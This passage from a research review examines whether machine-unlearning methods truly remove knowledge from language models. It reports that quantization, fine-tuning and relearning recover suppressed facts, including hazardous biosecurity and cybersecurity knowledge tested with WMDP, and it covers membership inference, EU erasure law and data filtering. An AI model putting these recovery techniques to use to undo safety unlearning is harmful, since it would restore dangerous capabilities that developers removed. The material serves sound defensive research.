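where max|w| is the largest weight in the group by absolute value. If that is 200, the steps are 25 wide with 4 bits and about 1.6 wide with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5. At 4 bits both values become 0 and the change disappears, while at 8 bits they remain different. Methods that preserve utility tend to make small changes, so the compressed unlearned model can end up close to the compressed original.

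The team tested this on MUSE. The table gives their scores for the news articles before and after 4-bit quantization. They ran the unlearning themselves, so some of the starting scores differ from those in the MUSE paper.

| Model | Word-for-word memorisation | Knowledge of the articles | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
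| Gradient ascent | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain-set loss | 0.0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 34.2 → 47.7 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 14.1 → 33.8 | 27.1 → 50.9 | 23.1 → 45.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 → 16.2 | 0.0 → 25.4 | 0.0 → 27.9 |
| NPO + retain-set loss | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 38.6 → 48.2 |

Across the methods that protect utility, on news and books together, the models kept an average of 21% of the target knowledge before quantization and 83% after it. Quantizing to 8 bits made little difference. The recovery is some of the clearest evidence for suppression, because quantization adds no information about the articles and the quantized retrained model provides a control. The quantized model unlearned with gradient ascent and a retain-set loss scored 50.1 on knowledge of the articles, much closer to the quantized original's 54.4 than to the retrained model's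 36.0.

Plain gradient ascent stayed at zero after the weights were rounded, but only because the model had collapsed. The model trained with NPO and no retain set had also collapsed, yet rounding restored about half of its original utility. Gradient ascent had probably moved the weights too far for rounding to undo, which would fit the theory that models drift faster under gradient ascent than under NPO.

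*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports the same pattern. After 4-bit quantization, plain ascent still scored zero on knowledge of the news articles. Ascent with a retain-set loss rose 22 points to 47.3, compared with 35.4 for the retrained model.

### Methods that resist recovery

If the changes to the weights are too small to survive quantization, larger ones might help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. For gradient ascent with a retain-set loss, this cut the knowledge score on the Harry Potter books after quantization from 33.7 to 4.8. But it also cut the model's score on a truthfulness test before quantization from 35.1 to 0.2. Newer methods reportedly do better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale* describes one that kept memorisation low on both MUSE datasets after 4-bit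 quantization, and *KUDA* (2026) describes another that resisted recovery at 4 and 8 bits, with some loss of utility at 4.

Relearning is harder to prevent. Yin and colleagues explain the weakness of existing methods in terms of the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct token minus that of the most likely other token. They measured it at the point in each answer where the model was least certain. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, unlearning stopped while the margin was still above the retrained model's. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter model whose general utility had collapsed after gradient ascent combined with a retain-set loss.

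Their remedy, Margin Calibration, keeps pushing the margin down after other losses have faded, and penalizes changes on unrelated text. It reduced the average overlap with the correct answers after relearning from 0.41 to 0.18, but also somewhat reduced utility on the retain set. It often pushes the margin well below the retrained model's. For the smallest model on TOFU's 10% set, the average margin ended about 31 log units lower. This makes the answers harder to recover, but it doesn't count as removal under Deeb and Roger's definition.

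Slow relearning can also mislead because a method may only make the network harder to train. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which aims to block harmful fine-tuning. Once they had searched widely enough for good training settings, they recovered as much from the treated model as from the original. The same doubt applies to *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026), which combines gradient ascent with random noise in the weights and treats slow relearning as the goal. Its experiments cover image classification and generation, so the results may not carry over to language models.

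Lee, Foote and colleagues have stronger grounds for claiming removal, because their method replaces old weights. They first suppress a capability by ordinary unlearning, then train a model with random weights to copy the result. The copy learns the visible behaviour and little of what lay behind it. To save computing, they can instead damage the unlearned model partially and repair it by the same copying:

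θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (fully random weights when β is also 1). At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute, which is still far more than the handful of updates in Jang's method requires.

Xu and colleagues found one method that may remove the knowledge from the weights. It combines ascent with a retain-set loss and updates only selected weights. Forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. Retain-set accuracy fell by 14 points. They call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible", but these runs did not test retraining the model on the forgotten text. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

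### When suppression may be enough

Fine-tuning, rounding and altering activations all require some control over the model. Users can't do any of them if a company lets them send questions but keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning service. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, conclude that none of the methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting, but that suppression can be enough under standard conditions when the aim is to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text. The company would still have to test the version it runs, since its own compression could undo the unlearning.

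Suppression also has to hold for indirect questions. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Jang's plain gradient ascent on three recent models. It removed 72% of Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on direct questions, but only 33% on questions that the model could answer by ruling out alternatives. Such questions may be easier to guess, which would explain part of the gap. On the much larger Qwen3-32B, gradient ascent removed only about 18% of the accuracy on either kind of question, so most of the knowledge was still accessible.

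## What this means for privacy requests and hazardous knowledge

A privacy request concerns particular records, perhaps a few emails or a medical letter. The person making it may only want the model to stop repeating those records, or may want nobody to be able to tell that the developer ever used them. Hazardous knowledge covers a broad area, such as parts of virology, and its removal has to withstand a determined user who may have the model's weights.

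Shankar and colleagues ask that unlearning weaken personal data in the model's internal representations. They set a higher standard for hazardous knowledge, asking for a model equivalent to one retrained without it. The lower standard for personal data makes sense if the concern is extraction, but it is too lenient for a person who wants no trace of their data to remain.

### How excessive forgetting can expose a record

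Jang's stopping rule sets a maximum for the two memorisation scores but no minimum, and the 2.7B model ended up less likely to reproduce the target text than text it had never seen (an EL10 of 1.6%, against 5.53%). This helps someone who fears that a chatbot will recite their address, but it may harm someone who wants to hide that their data was in the training set, because an unusually low score could reveal it.

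In the simplest membership inference attack, the attacker looks for text with an unusually low loss. Suppose a model that had never seen a certain letter would have an average loss of 3 per token on it, or a probability of about 5%. Training on the letter lowers the loss to 0.2, and gradient ascent then raises it to 9, or a probability of about 0.01%. An attacker who looks only for low losses will miss the letter. But if similar letters have losses between 2 and 4, a loss of 9 is as suspicious as a loss of 0.2, and the most likely explanation is that someone trained the model to avoid this text. Either way, the attacker needs a copy of the letter and access to the model's probabilities.

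In experiments on MUSE's news articles, gradient ascent with a retain-set loss had a leakage score of 108.1%. This corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98, so a membership inference attack could separate the forgotten articles from unseen ones almost perfectly.

Jang's figures don't show whether the 2.7B model had the same problem. EL10 and MA count correct tokens, not loss, and the final MA was only slightly below its threshold. Both are also averages, and a single unseen sequence can easily have an EL10 of zero. Jang and colleagues chose not to run membership inference attacks because they were interested in the extraction of specific text, not privacy risks in general.

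A two-sided rule would be better. The developer could stop once the loss on the target text reached the normal range for similar unseen text, and return to an earlier checkpoint if the loss rose above that range. This would still only approximate a retrained model, whose loss on the text depends on everything else it has learned about the person.

### Requests that do not match what the model knows

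Even a good stopping rule fails if the forget set contains the wrong text, and people who request deletion can't see what a model has memorised about them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested how such mismatches affect unlearning, using 20 of TOFU's invented authors. For each author, they used five facts the model had learned and the request covered, five it had learned but the request omitted, and five it had never learned.

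The first method tested was plain gradient ascent on the learned facts in the request. After 60 updates, the average probability of the correct answer had fallen from 0.995 to 0.312 on those facts. It fell to 0.624 on facts about the same authors that the request left out, and to 0.658 on facts about other authors. The omitted facts therefore declined little more than unrelated ones, and most of their decline was general damage to the model. A person who asks a developer to remove their address should not expect information about their employer to be removed as well.

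Kim's team then expanded the request to include the facts that the model had never learned. This hardly improved forgetting of the learned facts in the request, which ended at a probability of 0.292, but it lowered the probability of facts about other authors to 0.412. Gradient ascent pushes hardest on text to which the model already assigns low probability, so trying to unlearn something the model doesn't know can do a lot of harm. Consistent with this, the never-learned facts accounted for most of the estimated damage to the retain set in the team's gradient measurements.

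One proposed remedy is to prompt the model repeatedly about the person, keep the claims that recur in its outputs, and build the forget set from those. This finds only information that the prompts elicit. It also requires the developer to compile a profile of someone who has just asked for deletion. Output filters can have a similar drawback, because a company may have to keep a copy of the information to block it.

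### Erasure under European law

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to have organisations delete their personal data, with exceptions such as a legal obligation to keep it. Machine learning researchers often assume that this right extends to models trained on the data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is still debated, and that requiring a whole model to be deleted at one person's request would be an extreme reading of the law.

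In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even if the developer never meant the model to output such data. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or obtaining the data through queries, is insignificant. Authorities must consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

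Passing Jang's test would not establish this. The EDPB lists membership inference and regurgitation of training data among the attacks a developer might test, and notes that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covers. The EDPB also considers direct access to the model, so it could count against a developer if fine-tuning the model or rounding its weights recovers the unlearned data. The result may differ between a model that anyone can use and one that only a company's employees can use.

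The EDPB mentions unlearning as one of several possible safeguards. A developer could let people report that a model repeats their data and then assess "relevant unlearning techniques". Such safeguards can help a company argue that its interest in using the data outweighs the individual's, but that does not mean the EDPB accepts unlearning as erasure under Article 17. A report that the EDPB (2025) published in January describes the available techniques for erasing data from AI systems as early-stage research.

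If a developer has used personal data unlawfully, an authority can order the developer to erase part of the dataset. Where that is impossible, the authority can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model, if this is proportionate. The authority may consider whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining. The EDPB also suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it, so that people can exercise their rights while deletion is still easy.

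Bogen and colleagues argue that the right remedy depends on the complaint. If a person objects that a developer used their data without consent, retraining without the data resolves the objection, but suppression does not. If the person fears exposure, even retraining may fail. When a user enters that person's address and age, the retrained model may still infer that person's health from what it learned about similar people.

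Suppression has some legal precedent. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links from search results in Europe, but not necessarily to delete the underlying information. Bogen's team expect that regulators would judge suppression in a language model by whether the effort was reasonable and how hard the information is to extract afterwards. Researchers have often recovered supposedly forgotten text, so gradient ascent might not meet even this standard.

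### Hazardous knowledge and the WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, March 2024) proposed unlearning as a defence against the misuse of AI. The benchmark, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, written by experts at a cost of over $200,000. The questions test knowledge that is close to dangerous, and the team removed anything sensitive before publication. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since making a weapon takes more than knowing facts.

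One version of the paper has 4,157 questions and introduces an unlearning method called CUT, and another has 3,668 questions and a closely related method called RMU. The scores below are from the CUT version.

Li and colleagues got these results by testing LLMU, not Jang's method, and they cite Jang's paper only as related work. LLMU combines gradient ascent with a term that trains the model to give irrelevant answers and another that keeps its predictions on ordinary text stable. The task also differed, because Jang's team tested the same sequences that they unlearned, whereas Li's team unlearned a collection of related documents and then tested the model on questions it had not seen.

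The table compares LLMU with CUT and two other existing methods. MMLU tests general knowledge in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench rates the quality of a model's conversation from 1 to 10. Random guessing would score 25% on the first three tests.

| Model | MMLU (%) | Biosecurity (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 58.5 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B + LLMU | 45.2 | 59.5 | 38.2 | 1.00 |
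| Zephyr-7B + SCRUB | 53.7 | 45.2 | 38.4 | 7.09 |
| Zephyr-7B + SSD | 41.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 | 5.48 |
| Zephyr-7B + CUT | 57.0 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B | 72.9 | 76.3 | 45.8 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B + CUT | 69.0 | 30.9 | 29.2 | 7.11 |

LLMU did more harm to general knowledge than to the hazardous knowledge it was meant to remove. It removed about 15% of Zephyr's advantage over random guessing on biosecurity questions, but about 40% on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. The model's MT-Bench score was 1.00, the lowest possible, so it could no longer hold a useful conversation. These figures don't show how plain gradient ascent would have done, though the damage resembles the collapse in other experiments.

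CUT changes the model's activations instead of directly lowering the probability of a text. Li's team gave the original model a prompt describing it as a novice in a hazardous topic and another describing it as an expert. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction h, which they take to represent a lack of knowledge. Training then minimises

L = ‖M_new(x_f) − (M(x_f) + c·h)‖² + α‖M_new(x_r) − M(x_r)‖²

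Here M and M_new give the original and updated models' activations at a chosen layer, x_f is text from the forget set, and x_r is ordinary text. The constant c sets how far to push the activations, and α sets how strongly to protect everything else. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this loss has a fixed target and cannot fall below zero, so the updates shrink as the activations approach the target.

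On Zephyr, CUT reduced biosecurity accuracy almost to chance, while overall MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. But accuracy fell sharply on MMLU's questions about virology and computer security, subjects that doctors and security staff need to know. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefits would justify the loss of general ability.

### Whether the knowledge was gone

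Li's team also looked for leftover knowledge in the model's activations. They trained linear probes on half of the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that would make the model answer also failed, although the team tried it on just two questions. They concluded that CUT does more than hide the information, but acknowledged that it does not prevent relearning when users can download the model.

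Later tests did not support the stronger reading of these results. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the facts that RMU had supposedly removed, even though probes do badly on RMU models. Bogen and colleagues cite work in which training unlearned models on unrelated, harmless material restored hazardous capabilities. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence on safeguards added after training and found that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, could consistently undo them.

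O'Brien's team found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the benchmark's biosecurity questions, so a model with no relevant knowledge could beat CUT's 29.3%. The low score may mean that CUT disrupts how the model handles such questions, so it isn't good evidence that the knowledge is gone.

O'Brien's experiments support the same conclusion. On a question set that excluded the most guessable questions, models that had never seen most of the relevant text still scored higher than models treated with Circuit Breaking, another method that alters activations. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the untreated models that lacked the text scored at chance.

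### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues made those models by removing hazardous text before training. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. For the final stage of training, they also tried passing the flagged documents to a classifier, which restored almost half of them. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

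The filtered models performed as well as the unfiltered one on general benchmarks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology text related to the benchmark, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not raise their scores either.

The main drawback of filtering is that a developer has to choose what to exclude before training. Filtering an existing model's data means retraining the model, which Jang's method was meant to avoid. Filtering also removes harmless science. Bogen's team note that someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from ordinary school chemistry, so excluding everything relevant would mean excluding most of the subject.

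Filtering does not stop a model from using information that a user supplies. The filtered models did well on questions when O'Brien's team gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding Circuit Breaking made it harder for the models to use such passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text.

The resistance to fine-tuning also has limits. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to run a hundred could almost certainly run more. They think good training data would be harder to obtain, but they did not test how much of it an attacker would need. Their models were weak by current standards, since they stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP biology questions.

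### Restricting access to the weights

Suppression is much more useful in a closed model than in a downloadable one. A company that keeps its model's weights private can filter prompts and answers, watch for misuse and replace the model if a safeguard fails. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies, and anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune them.

Li and colleagues suggest giving the public an unlearned model and letting approved users, such as virologists and security researchers, use the original. This would reduce the harm to legitimate work, but the company would have to verify its customers' identities and intentions. O'Brien's team propose a variation in which the company filters hazardous text from the training data and gives only trusted users access to a database of that text. The filtered model can still use information supplied to it, which would be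 an advantage in this arrangement.

Closed models also have drawbacks. Outside researchers can't inspect them fully, users depend on the company's decisions, and filters still miss some attacks. Restricting one model does little to stop people from using others. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that downloadable models lag the best closed ones by six to twelve months, so withholding the weights may only delay access to the same knowledge.
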